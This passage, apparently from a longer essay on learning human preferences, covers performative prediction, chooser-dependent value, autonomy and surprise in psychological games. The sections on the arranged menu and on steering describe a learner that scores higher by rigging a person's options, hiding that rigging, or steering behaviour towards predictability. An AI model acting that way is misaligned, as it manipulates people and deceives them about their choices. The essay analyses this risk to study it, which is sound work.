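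*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) applies the same idea to strict contrarians. In one of its examples, the reaction to forecasts is exactly Omar's. A learner that uses only the latest data alternates forever between forecasting 0 and 1. If it uses the whole history, its forecasts approach one half. For Omar, these forecasts alternate between exactly 50%, after which he has coffee, and slightly more than 50%, after which he has tea.

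They prove a much more general result about *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the learner picks at random among all the models that such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable and gets closer to stable over time. This holds however people react, even if their reactions are discontinuous. Using a mixture also avoids having to find a single stable model, which can be PPAD-hard (at least as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points in many dimensions) when people react strongly.

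But the mixture is correct only on average. A forecast of about 50% matches how often Omar has coffee in the long run, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether he will have it on a particular morning.

For a single number like Ana's forecast, bisection is quicker than retraining. The learner announces 50%, and Ana has coffee on 73% of mornings, so the fixed point must be higher. It then announces 75%, and she has coffee on 50%, so the fixed point must be lower. Finally it announces 62.5%, halfway between the two, and she has coffee on 62.2%. Three announcements are enough, but each needs a long trial, because after 100 mornings the observed frequency is typically still off by about five percentage points.

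### Predictions that nobody announces

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't always help. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's psychological games, utility can depend on beliefs. In one of these games, a player, here called Tom, does the opposite of what another player, Lena, expects, without any wish to defy her. Lena can *stay*, which gives Tom $5, or *reach*, which lets Tom choose between two outcomes. If he *takes*, he gets $9 and she gets $1. If he *gives*, the amounts are reversed.

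Tom likes to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Let p be the probability that Lena gives to his taking. If she reaches, she expects him to receive 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars. Battigalli and Dufwenberg measure her kindness by comparing this with the average of what he would get from her two options:

$$(1+8p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[5 + (1+8p)\big] = 4p - 2$$

By the same measure, Tom's kindness is −4 if he takes and 4 if he gives. His utility is his money plus θ times the product of his kindness and hers, where θ is how much he cares about reciprocity. Giving is better for him when

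$$1 + 4\theta(4p-2) > 9 - 4\theta(4p-2), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4\theta}$$

Suppose θ is 1, so the threshold is ¾. If Lena was sure Tom would take, reaching was generous, and he wants to give. If she was sure he would give, she was leaving him $1 when she could have left him $5, so he wants to take. Tom therefore wants to change any definite plan that she anticipates. There is a fixed point, however, if he takes with probability ¾ and she expects exactly that, because both options are then worth 5 to him and he has no reason to change.

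Lena never tells Tom what she expects, so he reacts to his own estimate of it. A person can do the same with a silent learner if she can work out what it has predicted. Scriven based his 1965 argument on this possibility. He calls a person *contrapredictive* if she values proving a predictor wrong more than any difference between the options themselves. Ana is contrapredictive because c is greater than u in her formula. One of Scriven's examples is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent doesn't say that the driver will crash again, but the refusal makes the prediction obvious, and the driver may prove it wrong by taking more care.

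In Scriven's main case, the chooser has all the predictor's information, including the laws it uses, and time to work through it before choosing, so nobody needs to tell her the prediction or hint at it. If that information implied that she would choose coffee, she could work this out and choose tea. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not", he writes. He accepts that we may be able to explain her choice afterwards. A chooser who can't reproduce the prediction can toss a coin between two options, which limits any predictor to being right half the time.

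The predictor can't succeed just by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the chooser can reproduce the reversal too. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) offers a better reply. It argues that Scriven assumes without saying so that predictor and chooser can both finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to calculate what she will do, including her attempt to reproduce its own calculation. To defy the prediction, she has to reproduce all of that. How much computing each one needs depends on how much the other does, as in an arms race where each country wants more weapons than its rival.

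Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, some chooser could escape it. They also think that for any chooser, some predictor could do enough calculation to predict her. Scriven needs a chooser who could escape every possible predictor, and they see no reason to believe one could exist. A chooser who could always calculate for longer than her opponent would meet this need, but if the predictor had the same ability, both would go on calculating forever.

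Later writers have argued about what the paradox implies for free will. Takács uses it to argue against scientific determinism in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2023) denies that the paradox shows that a deterministic universe is unpredictable.

That dispute doesn't need to be settled for a learner in a kitchen. Ana can't reproduce a large model's calculations in her head, so the model could predict her secretly even if she wanted to defy it. Lewis and Richardson describe this situation, in which the predictor has the advantage. But the model loses that advantage when it announces its prediction or puts the coffee on, because Ana then learns the result without calculating anything. Scriven advises a predictor with secret knowledge of someone to save it until there is a lot to gain, because using it gives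 it away. That advice is sensible in a war but doesn't suit a household assistant, whose predictions are only useful if it acts on them.

### Correct forecasts that people would reject

A fixed point tells the learner which forecast will come true. It doesn't tell the learner whether Ana wants to hear it. We can compare the average value of her mornings under different announcements, counting both her drink and her dislike of being predicted:

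| What the loudspeaker says | How often she has coffee | Average value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 2.73 |
| "You will choose coffee" | 27% | 1.73 |
| "There is a 62.4% chance that you will choose coffee" | 62.4% | 1.56 |
| "You will choose tea" | 95% | 2.86 |

The only correct forecast in the table is the worst for her. The false announcement of tea is the best, slightly better than silence, because it makes tea so unattractive that she rarely picks it by mistake. She might well object to being lied to every morning, but the model leaves out that objection too.

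Rewarding the learner for accuracy doesn't necessarily produce the correct forecast. At the fixed point, the expected squared error is 0.235. If the learner announces 58%, she has coffee on 66% of mornings, and the error falls to 0.230. This forecast is wrong, but it makes her behaviour a little easier to predict. In performative prediction, the *optimal* model is the one with the lowest loss after people react, and it need not be stable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes arrangements that avoid this incentive. In one, many traders bet in a prediction market. If each has little influence on the market's forecast, the forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

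The incentive is stronger with people who follow predictions. Felix likes coffee as much as Ana does, but he enjoys going along with the loudspeaker, so c is −4 and R(p) = σ(8p − 3). When the loudspeaker is silent, he has coffee on 73% of mornings. R has three fixed points, at about 10%, 21% and 99%. If the loudspeaker announces a 10% chance of coffee, he has coffee on 10% of mornings, so the forecast is correct even though he prefers coffee. A learner that retrains on his latest choices will end up at 10% if its first forecast is below 21%, and at 99% if it is above, so its conclusion about his taste depends on its first forecast.

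Palacio-Vera finds a similar contrast in a model of large groups. He calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". When nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, and a public prediction that everyone believes can be correct even if no correct private prediction is possible. With enough hermits, the group settles into an equilibrium that doesn't depend on the forecast.

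Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to predict well. It can *learn* existing patterns, or it can *steer* people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The squared error for Felix is about 0.09 at the 10% forecast and 0.007 at the 99% forecast. A learner rewarded for accuracy would therefore steer him to 99% because the error is lower there, not because he likes coffee.

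*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve taste. After a forecast p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A learner that alternates at random between 0.5 and very slightly more is almost perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as it forecasts. But its squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example, because the outcome is still a coin toss. Forecasting either 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.01. These two forecasts are equally accurate but bring about opposite outcomes, so a learner that aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the outcome people would prefer.

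## What does it take to satisfy someone who wants to choose for themselves?

Someone who wants to choose for herself can lose something even when a learner gives her exactly what she would have picked. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a rational person can care about who chooses, and that standard models of rational choice need significant changes to allow for this.

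Sen gives the example of a garden party. A guest can see which chair is the most comfortable, and she would be delighted if a bossy host ordered her to sit in it. When the host lets her choose, she takes a worse one, perhaps because heading straight for the best would look greedy. Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, which is who ends up in which chair, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how that came about and who did the choosing. The guest ranks comprehensive outcomes and takes the best one available to her, so she looks inconsistent only to someone who records just who sits where.

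Preferences can also depend on the menu, meaning the set of available options, as with the polite dinner guest and her piece of cake. Sen therefore makes a person's ranking conditional on both the menu and who is choosing.

An ordinary IRL learner would serve the guest at the garden party badly. Suppose the comfortable chair is worth 10 to her and the other one 8, but embarrassment lowers the comfortable chair's value by 4 if she takes it herself. At every party she therefore takes the less comfortable chair, since 8 is more than 6. A learner that has observed her for years concludes that she likes that chair better. If asked to seat her, it puts her there, and she gets 8 instead of the 10 she would get from being given the comfortable chair.

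### When should the learner step back?

Sen's guest is better off when somebody else decides. Many people have the opposite kind of chooser-dependence. Suppose Ruth is buying a chair for her garden with a learner's help. The best chair in the shop is worth 10 to her and the next best 8, and having picked the chair herself adds 3. If the learner orders the best chair, she gets 10. If she goes to the shop, she finds the best one 80% of the time, so on average she gets

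$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 8 + 3 = 12.6$$

The learner should step back, although it knows more about chairs than she does. It should do so even if she is certain to pick the wrong one, since 8 + 3 is still more than 10. In general, let d be what choosing adds, g the gap between the two options and q the chance that she picks the better one. Stepping back is right when

$$d > (1-q)\,g$$

For Ruth's chair, the 3 points she gains by choosing for herself outweigh the 0.4 points she loses on average through mistakes. If she were choosing between two treatments for a serious illness, with a gap of 40 points between them, she would lose 8 points on average through mistakes, which is more than the 3 she gains.

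A learner whose reward function covers only chairs can't reach this conclusion. It values Ruth's trip to the shop at 9.6, which is a weighted average of the two chairs' values, 10 and 8, and no such average can exceed 10. Once it has identified the best chair, it will therefore always order it. It may let her choose while it is still unsure, because her choice is useful information. If it would find the best chair only 70% of the time, ordering one is worth 9.4 and leaving the choice to her is worth 9.6. This reason disappears as the learner improves. When its accuracy passes 80%, it orders the chair itself, and the value to Ruth drops from 12.6 to about 9.6.

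Observing more of her shopping doesn't help. Every chair she picks herself gets the 3 points, so she compares 13 with 11 instead of 10 with 8. The difference is 2 either way, and under the noisily rational rule only the difference affects her choices.

The obvious repair is to add the chooser's identity to the state:

| Chair | The learner orders it | Ruth picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 13 |
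| Next best | 8 | 11 |

With these four numbers, the learner compares 10 with 12.6 and leaves the decision to her. Economists use the same device. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), write a person's utility as V(x, p, c), where x is what she gets, p is any price she pays for the right to choose, and c is 1 if she chooses and 0 if someone else does. They then split it in two:

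$$V(x,p,c) = \tilde V(x,p) + \Delta(x,p,c), \qquad \Delta(x,p,0) = 0$$

The second term, Δ, is how much choosing adds or takes away. For Ruth, it is 3 whichever chair she picks. For Sen's guest, it is −4 for picking the comfortable chair and 0 for picking the other.

### What people pay to decide

Δ is hard to measure because people usually expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would, which also gives them a reason to keep a decision. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) accounted for this by asking participants how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly, and letting them bet on either person. Based on these estimates, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

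Owens and colleagues warn that researchers who infer people's beliefs from such bets may overestimate how overconfident people are. An IRL learner whose reward function covers only money would make the same mistake by treating a wish for control as a bias in the planner. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2016), in *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, also found that people would pay to control their own payoffs in a simple task, even though they had all the information they needed to earn the most. Overconfidence didn't explain this choice.

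*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. Participants chose a project that affected more than one person, so some may have valued power over others as well as control over their own affairs. Power companies' interest in controlling household electricity use remotely prompted Korting's study, which found a premium of 9% to 32% above what the decision was worth in itself. The premium varied with the stakes and the probability of losing control.

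Freundt and colleagues removed the ordinary reason to choose for oneself by offering people options they liked equally. Each of their 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 with a 75% chance. The other paid 600 or a larger prize with equal chances, and a program adjusted the larger prize until the participant seemed indifferent. The participant then decided ten times, at different prices, whether to choose between those two lotteries herself or let an anonymous participant do it. The stranger earned a fixed amount either way. Because the participant liked both lotteries equally, the stranger couldn't choose badly for her, and she had no reason to pay unless she cared about choosing.

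On average, people gave up 5.0% of the decision's expected value to choose for themselves. But preferences varied widely, with 53.8% willing to pay to choose, 19.1% unwilling to pay either way, and 27.1% willing to pay to have the stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose gave up 14% on average, and those who wanted to delegate gave up 9%. The overall average was slightly higher, at 5.6%, among the half of the sample whose choices were most consistent, so badly measured indifference probably doesn't explain the result.

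These figures make Ruth look unusual, since her 3 points are 30% of the value of the best chair. At the average participant's 5%, choosing would add only 0.5 points, and going to the shop would be worth 10.1 against 10 for having the learner order. A learner that applied the average to everyone would always leave the choice to the person, and would be wrong about nearly half of them. Prices for lotteries may not carry over to chairs, and Freundt and colleagues expect the preference to depend heavily on context. They also can't rule out that some people were paying to avoid randomness, since a stranger's choice between two lotteries is much like a coin toss.

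When people could delegate to an actual coin toss instead of a stranger, the average premium fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay to choose. So people seem to pay partly to keep another person out of the decision. A learner falls somewhere between the stranger and the coin, because it isn't a person but does act on a view of what she wants.

### Which decisions people hand to AI

In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), the same participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI and to another person. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more to the AI. This fits the coin result but is harder to reconcile with the scenario experiments described earlier, in which people found help from an AI more threatening than help from a human. However, those experiments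 concerned offers of help with a task, not decisions to hand one over.

A negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), found that people tended to prefer an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, even though letting it negotiate brought economic gains. Those who preferred the adviser often wrote that they liked staying in control, while those who preferred the delegate were glad to be spared the effort. The paper bases its explanation about control on these results and leaves it for future experiments to measure.

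The finding closest to IRL comes from *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer. Most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised expected winnings. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to infer what they would want from their earlier choices. Dissatisfaction with what the algorithms chose wasn't the main reason. After a lottery paid nothing, people were also quicker to leave the preference-learning algorithm, but not the one that maximised expected winnings. Some may have disliked having an algorithm model them, while others may just have found "the most money on average" easier to check than "what you would have wanted".

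People willingly delegate some decisions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks an AI agent could do for them. Participants were more willing to hand over travel and communication than physical health, mental health or professional work. Those who thought automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, and those who expected to save money wanted more. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for other factors. In their written answers, many participants were content for the AI to do most of the work as long as they kept some oversight or the final say.

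Ruth, then, might want to pick her own garden chair and never think about her electricity tariff. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022) reviews experiments that suggest when choosing for themselves makes people more satisfied. People were more satisfied with something they had chosen than with the same thing imposed on them if they saw the choice as a matter of pleasure, but not if they saw it as practical. Choosing also didn't increase satisfaction when people couldn't tell the options apart.

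### The arranged menu

Under the repaired reward function, which uses the four numbers in Ruth's table, a learner scores higher by rigging her options than by stepping back. It can show her a page with only two chairs, the best one and a wobbly plastic one that she would never buy. She picks the best chair herself, so this plan scores 13 points. Letting her choose at the shop scores only 12.6, because she sometimes makes a mistake there.

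The table allows for only one chooser, which is a problem when the learner decides what Ruth can choose from. If the learner knows what she would pick from any page it could show her, then by choosing the page it also chooses the chair. Ruth still picks the chair from that page, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can't record both choices.

The learner could also apply Sen's other condition, the menu, by counting the 3 points only if the page includes every chair Ruth might seriously want. The rigged page is then worth 10, and the open shop is again worth more. But suppose the learner shows her all the chairs and raises her chance of picking the best one to 95%. It could do this by giving that chair the most flattering photograph, or by measuring how well each chair supports her back and telling her the results. Both are worth 12.9, because the menu, the chooser and the odds are the same.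 Yet many people would say that the measurements helped Ruth choose, while the photograph helped the learner choose for her. To distinguish the two cases, the reward function must also depend on how the learner influenced her.

Every shop has to list its chairs in some order, so Ruth's wish to choose for herself can't require that nobody arrange her options. A shop that lists chairs by price affects what she buys, but it would have used that order whatever she was going to pick. The learner, by contrast, designed its page around a prediction of her choice.

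### Real influence or the feeling of it

Whether the rigged page is worth 13 or 10 to Ruth depends on what the 3 points are for. Psychologists usually treat autonomy as an experience. Botti and colleagues define it as the feeling that one's actions come from oneself, whether or not one can affect the outcome. A game-show contestant who picks one of three closed doors has autonomy in this sense, though she has no idea which door hides the car. If this feeling is all Ruth wants, the rigged page gives it to her as long as she doesn't find out that it's rigged, so the learner has a reason to keep it from her. Botti and colleagues call for research into what happens when people misjudge how free they are, and don't assume that such mistakes are harmless.

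Even the feeling of having chosen may be hard to fake. People like an option more, and will pay more for it, when they see it as one of a set than when they see it alone. But according to the same review, considering poor alternatives makes people feel less free, so the plastic chair could make Ruth feel less free too. André and colleagues discuss a theory that people feel autonomous mainly when they have to resolve a conflict, such as one between present and future or right and wrong. If so, a page with one obvious answer would give Ruth hardly any sense of having chosen.

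On the other view, autonomy requires abilities that a person can lack without noticing. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that autonomy in an area of life consists of the competence to make informed judgements there and the capacity to form values that are genuinely one's own. After ten years of rigged pages, Ruth could feel that she had chosen everything in her garden, but she would have had no practice at judging chairs and no chance to discover that she prefers wood to metal.

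An older experiment that André and colleagues describe complicates both views. Staff at a nursing home told some residents that they were responsible for their own well-being and gave them a plant to look after. They told others that the staff were responsible, and let them say how the staff should care for the plant. Only the residents who did the work became more alert and active. If the staff followed the instructions, both groups influenced what happened to the plant, so influence over the result may not be enough. But the staff had also told the two groups different things about who was responsible for them, and that alone could explain the difference. Still, a learner that asks Ruth what she wants and then orders it may not give her everything she would get from going to the shop.

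People can want either a feeling or the real thing, so we can't use psychology to settle which view fits Ruth. A roller-coaster rider wants only the feeling of danger, but someone who wants her friends to like her usually doesn't want them to pretend. We could describe the rigged page to Ruth in advance and ask whether she would accept it if she were sure to forget the conversation. If she refuses even though she knows she would feel just as free, she wants real influence, and the page is worth 10 to her.

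### Would a good enough learner work this out?

Designers may not need to write a preference for autonomy into a reward function, because a system that was good at learning human preferences would learn this one too. In an online discussion of AI alignment, one participant worried that a learned model of what people want might leave out this preference, particularly if designers relied on the model's internal representations as well as its predictions. Another replied that designers would use the model only to predict what people want in unfamiliar situations, such as when judging a new kind of plan. This participant argued that such a model would have to apply many human judgements to new cases, and saw no reason to think autonomy would be harder to learn than the rest.

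The worried participant largely agreed that a system that correctly learned abstract preferences would also learn the one for autonomy, and that it would make bad predictions if it didn't. But the participant still doubted whether the system could consider this preference as a hypothesis at all, especially if its designers meant it to learn only fairly concrete wants. The participant was also interested in the preference as a possible starting point for a model of corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

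Ruth's case supports the narrower doubt, since a learner that considers only reward functions over chairs will never find her 3 points. Today's language models don't have that limitation, because they learn from text in which people often complain about others deciding for them. But a model can know that Ruth wants to choose without knowing whether she wants to have chosen or just to feel that she chose. If it learned mostly from people who had no idea how anyone had arranged their options, both interpretations fit what those people said equally well. The rigged page can satisfy only the wish to feel that she chose, and a wrong prediction about it may never be noticed, because a customer who doesn't know about the rigging will report that she is happy with her choice.

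## Can a learner please someone who values surprise?

Ruth would probably object if she found out how the learner had arranged her page of chairs. Someone who likes surprises, by contrast, wants the learner to hide something from her, even when she knows it is doing so. Her enjoyment depends on what she expects, and the learner influences her expectations through its announcements and habits.

Wanting to surprise the learner is different from wanting to be surprised by it. The man who orders tea to falsify the guess in the sealed envelope needs the learner to be wrong about him, whereas someone who wants to be surprised only needs to be unable to predict the learner.

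### A gift every month

Clara's household assistant buys her a gift every month, either a novel or a record. A novel is worth 5 to her and a record 4. Surprise adds 3 times the probability she had given to getting the other gift. If she was 90% sure of a novel and gets a record, the record is worth 4 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.7.

A learner that knows only that Clara prefers novels will give her one every month. She will soon expect this, and each novel will then be worth only 5 to her. A record would be worth 7 at that point, but if the learner switches to records permanently, she will come to expect those, and each will be worth 4.

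Suppose Clara has had time to learn how often she gets each gift, and let p be the chance of a novel. A novel is then worth 5 + 3(1 − p) and a record 4 + 3p, so the average value of her gifts is

$$V(p) = p\,[5 + 3(1-p)] + (1-p)\,[4+3p] = 4 + 7p - 6p^2$$

| Chance of a novel | Value of a novel | Value of a record | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7/12 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 6.04 |
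| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

At p = 2/3 the two gifts are worth the same, so the learner can't do better by departing from what Clara expects. This is the only equilibrium. Ruffle (1999), in *Gift giving with emotions*, similarly found that when givers also feel pride and embarrassment, the only equilibrium for some beliefs and costs is a random one.

The average is highest at p = 7/12, but a novel is then worth half a point more than a record, so on any given day the learner would do better to give a novel. If it keeps doing so, Clara will notice and expect novels more often, until p is back at 2/3. To stay at 7/12, the learner has to *commit*, which means fixing its policy in advance and following it even when another gift would please her more that day.

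Ordinary decision problems never require a random policy. If a novel were always worth 5 and a record always 4, any mixture would be worth something in between, so always giving the novel would be best. More generally, when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the rewards don't depend on the policy, some non-random policy is at least as good as every random one. Clara's case is different because changing p also changes what each gift is worth, which puts a p² in the formula.

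*Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies such preferences in general. It models a person's total utility as her ordinary expected utility plus the error that the best possible forecaster would still make. One example is a sports fan who gets 1 if her team wins and −1 if it loses, plus γ times the squared error of the forecast. If her team wins with probability p, the match is worth 2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p) to her. With γ = 1, her favorite option is a 75% chance of winning, which is worth 1.25 to her, compared with 1 for a certain win. If γ is one half or less, she prefers the certain win.

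Measuring surprise by squared error would also remove the learner's reason to cheat. Suppose Clara's bonus is 6(1 − p)² for a novel and 6p² for a record, which gives the same average as before. At p = 7/12 both gifts are worth 6.04, so the best policy is also an equilibrium. Whether the learner needs to commit therefore depends on exactly how Clara's pleasure grows as a gift becomes less likely, which a learner would have trouble measuring.

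### Surprise and suspense

Clara may also enjoy the wait. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, consider an audience that learns the outcome of a story or match in steps. Let μₜ(θ) be the probability that the audience gives to outcome θ after step t. In their baseline version,

$$\text{surprise}_t = \sqrt{\sum_\theta \big(\mu_t(\theta)-\mu_{t-1}(\theta)\big)^2} \qquad \text{suspense}_t = \sqrt{E_t \sum_\theta \big(\mu_{t+1}(\theta)-\mu_t(\theta)\big)^2}$$

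Surprise is how far beliefs have just moved, and suspense is how far they are likely to move next.

Suppose Clara thinks a novel has a 2/3 chance. If she unwraps a novel, both probabilities move by 1/3, and her surprise is √(2/9), or 0.47. If she unwraps a record, they move by 2/3, and her surprise is 0.94. Her suspense beforehand is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

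Now suppose she knows that the learner will drop a hint a week earlier, which will move her belief in a novel to either 87% or 13%. She feels suspense of 0.47 before the hint and 0.47 again before unwrapping the gift, for a total of 0.94. Ely and colleagues prove that the best policy for suspense spreads it evenly over the steps in this way and doesn't settle the outcome until the last one. The hint is therefore good for Clara if she likes suspense, but if she cares only about the moment of unwrapping, as in the gift example, it halves her average bonus from 1.33 points to 0.67.

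The best policy for surprise sometimes reveals the outcome early, which creates another commitment problem. A novelist who has solved the mystery halfway through the book would be tempted to add another twist, and readers who know this won't believe the mystery is solved.

Some evidence supports these definitions. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports a task based on Blackjack, in which the formula helped to explain how much suspense people felt. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, analysed television audiences for English Premier League football minute by minute. They found that the number of viewers was affected by suspense, surprise and what they call shock, the gap between the current odds and those before the match. However, people who enjoy suspense in football may not enjoy it elsewhere. Ely and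 colleagues note that people feel little suspense about an outcome they don't care about, and that someone waiting for the result of surgery is not in the mood for entertainment.

### The executioner's schedule

A learner may also need to choose when to surprise someone. Philosophers know this problem as the hangman's paradox, and *The paradox of prediction*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, retells it. A prisoner hears that he will hang one day this week, Monday to Friday, and that he won't know the day in advance. He reasons that it can't be Friday, since by Thursday night he would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. He concludes that he won't hang at all, and the executioner surprises him on Wednesday. In another version, a teacher announces a surprise exam.

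Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, asks which day an executioner should choose if he wants to surprise the prisoner as much as possible. He concludes that the executioner can't surprise the prisoner at all, because the executioner can't commit in advance to a random schedule.

If the prisoner is still alive on Thursday morning, an execution on Friday can't surprise him, so the executioner will act on Thursday if there is any chance of surprising him then. The prisoner can work this out, so he is certain he will be executed on Thursday, and that doesn't surprise him either. The same reasoning applies to Wednesday and each earlier day, so the prisoner correctly expects the executioner on Monday.

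An executioner who can commit does much better. Ely and colleagues describe a version by Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal (2000) in which the surprise is −ln p, where p is the chance of hanging that day, given that the prisoner has survived so far. Working backwards from Friday gives the best schedule for a five-day week:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
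| Chance of choosing this day | 16% | 17% | 17% | 18% | 32% |
| Chance if the prisoner is still alive | 16% | 20% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| Surprise if it happens | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0 |

Friday is the most likely day, although it is the only one that can't surprise him. The high chance of Friday keeps him unsure on all the other days. The average surprise is 0.98, barely more than the 0.96 he would get if every day were equally likely.

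Sober (1998), in *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, also concludes that the teacher should leave some chance of holding the exam on the last day. He models the exam as matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. On this account, the prisoner's first step, ruling out Friday, is a mistake.

Suppose a learner has promised Clara a surprise breakfast one day next week. If it replans each morning, it is in the same position as the executioner, and she can expect the breakfast on Monday. If it picks the day at random on Sunday and sticks to it, it can surprise her. With the monthly gifts, the learner lost only 0.04 points without commitment. Commitment matters more here because a breakfast on the last possible day can't be a surprise, whereas either a novel or a record can.

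### When a gift is either expected or not

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti included a surprise gift among their examples when they introduced psychological games in 1989. The giver chooses between flowers and chocolates and enjoys surprising the recipient, so she sends whichever gift the recipient expects less. Sending each gift with equal probability is an equilibrium, but choosing either one with certainty is not.

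That solution assumes that surprise varies smoothly with probability. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) suggests that people's feelings may be coarser. In its framework, utility depends on which statements in some language are true, and the language may be unable to express small differences in probability. It might contain "Alice is certain that Bob will propose" but not "Alice thinks there is a 62% chance that Bob will propose".

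In their example, Bob wants to propose to Alice only if she isn't expecting it. His payoff is 1 if he proposes when she doesn't expect it or waits when she does, and 0 otherwise. If his payoff instead changes smoothly with her belief, there is an equilibrium in which he proposes with probability one half. But if "expecting" means being certain, there is no equilibrium. If there is any chance that he won't propose, an Alice with accurate beliefs isn't certain that he will, so Bob does strictly better by proposing and should do it for sure. But if he is sure to propose, she is certain that he will, and he should wait.

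Bjorndahl and colleagues give their formal proof for a related game, a prisoner's dilemma between two proud players. Each normally does better by defecting, but gets −1 for defecting if the other was certain they would. If Alice cooperates with some positive probability, Bob isn't certain that she will defect, so the usual payoffs apply and she should never cooperate. But if she never cooperates, he is certain that she will defect, and she would do better to cooperate. This contradiction comes from a jump in the payoffs, like the jump in Omar's reactions that left him without a correct forecast.

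A learner that can commit to odds doesn't need an equilibrium. Suppose Clara gets all 3 points for surprise if she had thought the gift less likely than not, and none otherwise. Then no odds are an equilibrium, because whenever she thinks one gift is likelier, the learner should give the other, and if she thinks they're equally likely, it should give a novel. But if the learner commits to giving novels 51% of the time, every record is a surprise, and her gifts are worth 5.98 on average.

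Bjorndahl and colleagues also describe a harder case. Bob won't propose if Alice even suspects he will, or if she suspects that he thinks she might, and so on without end. They prove that neither proposing nor waiting is then *rationalizable*, meaning that no consistent set of beliefs about each other's reasoning can justify either choice. Most people would probably care about only the first level or two of suspicion.

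### People who like to surprise others

Some people will pay to surprise someone else. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, asked 191 students to divide €14 with an anonymous recipient. The recipients had guessed how much people would give on average, without knowing that the givers would learn their guesses. Each giver said how much they would give for each of 19 possible guesses.

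Across pairs, the guesses barely correlated with the amounts recipients received. But 53.9% of the givers responded to the guesses in a statistically significant way. Most of these, like the guilty taxi passenger, gave more to people who expected more. The other 30.1% of them (16.2% of all givers) gave more to people who expected less. Khalmetski and colleagues explain this as a taste for pleasant surprises, since low expectations are easier to exceed. In a second experiment, people gave less when the recipient couldn't tell whether they had known her expectations, so they also seem to care whether she can see that the surprise was intentional.

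Someone who gives less to a recipient who expects €9 out of €14 may instead think she is greedy, and have no interest in surprising anyone. In a similar experiment, Fornwagner and a colleague found that people gave more as the recipient's expectations rose, until she expected about half the money, and gave less beyond that point.

How much people like surprising others also seems to depend on the situation. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, used the same method in a game where two players contribute to a shared fund. Among players whose response was statistically significant, guilt mattered more than surprise for 95% and less for 5%.

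A learner can't infer from any of these results whether someone likes to *be* surprised. For *The Paradox of Surprise*, Vanhamme, Lindgreen and Beverland (2021) collected 48 people's stories about gifts and interviewed eight more people. Some enjoyed surprising others but preferred not to be surprised themselves. If Clara throws surprise parties for her friends, the learner shouldn't conclude that she wants one.

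### Unexpected recommendations

Designers of recommender systems often aim for *serendipity*, or recommendations that are both unexpected and welcome, but these two qualities can conflict. *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025) measures serendipity as the average of how unexpected and how successful students found a recommendation, but notes that very unexpected courses often seem less relevant. An average can give a very surprising but boring course the same score as one that is moderately surprising and moderately interesting.

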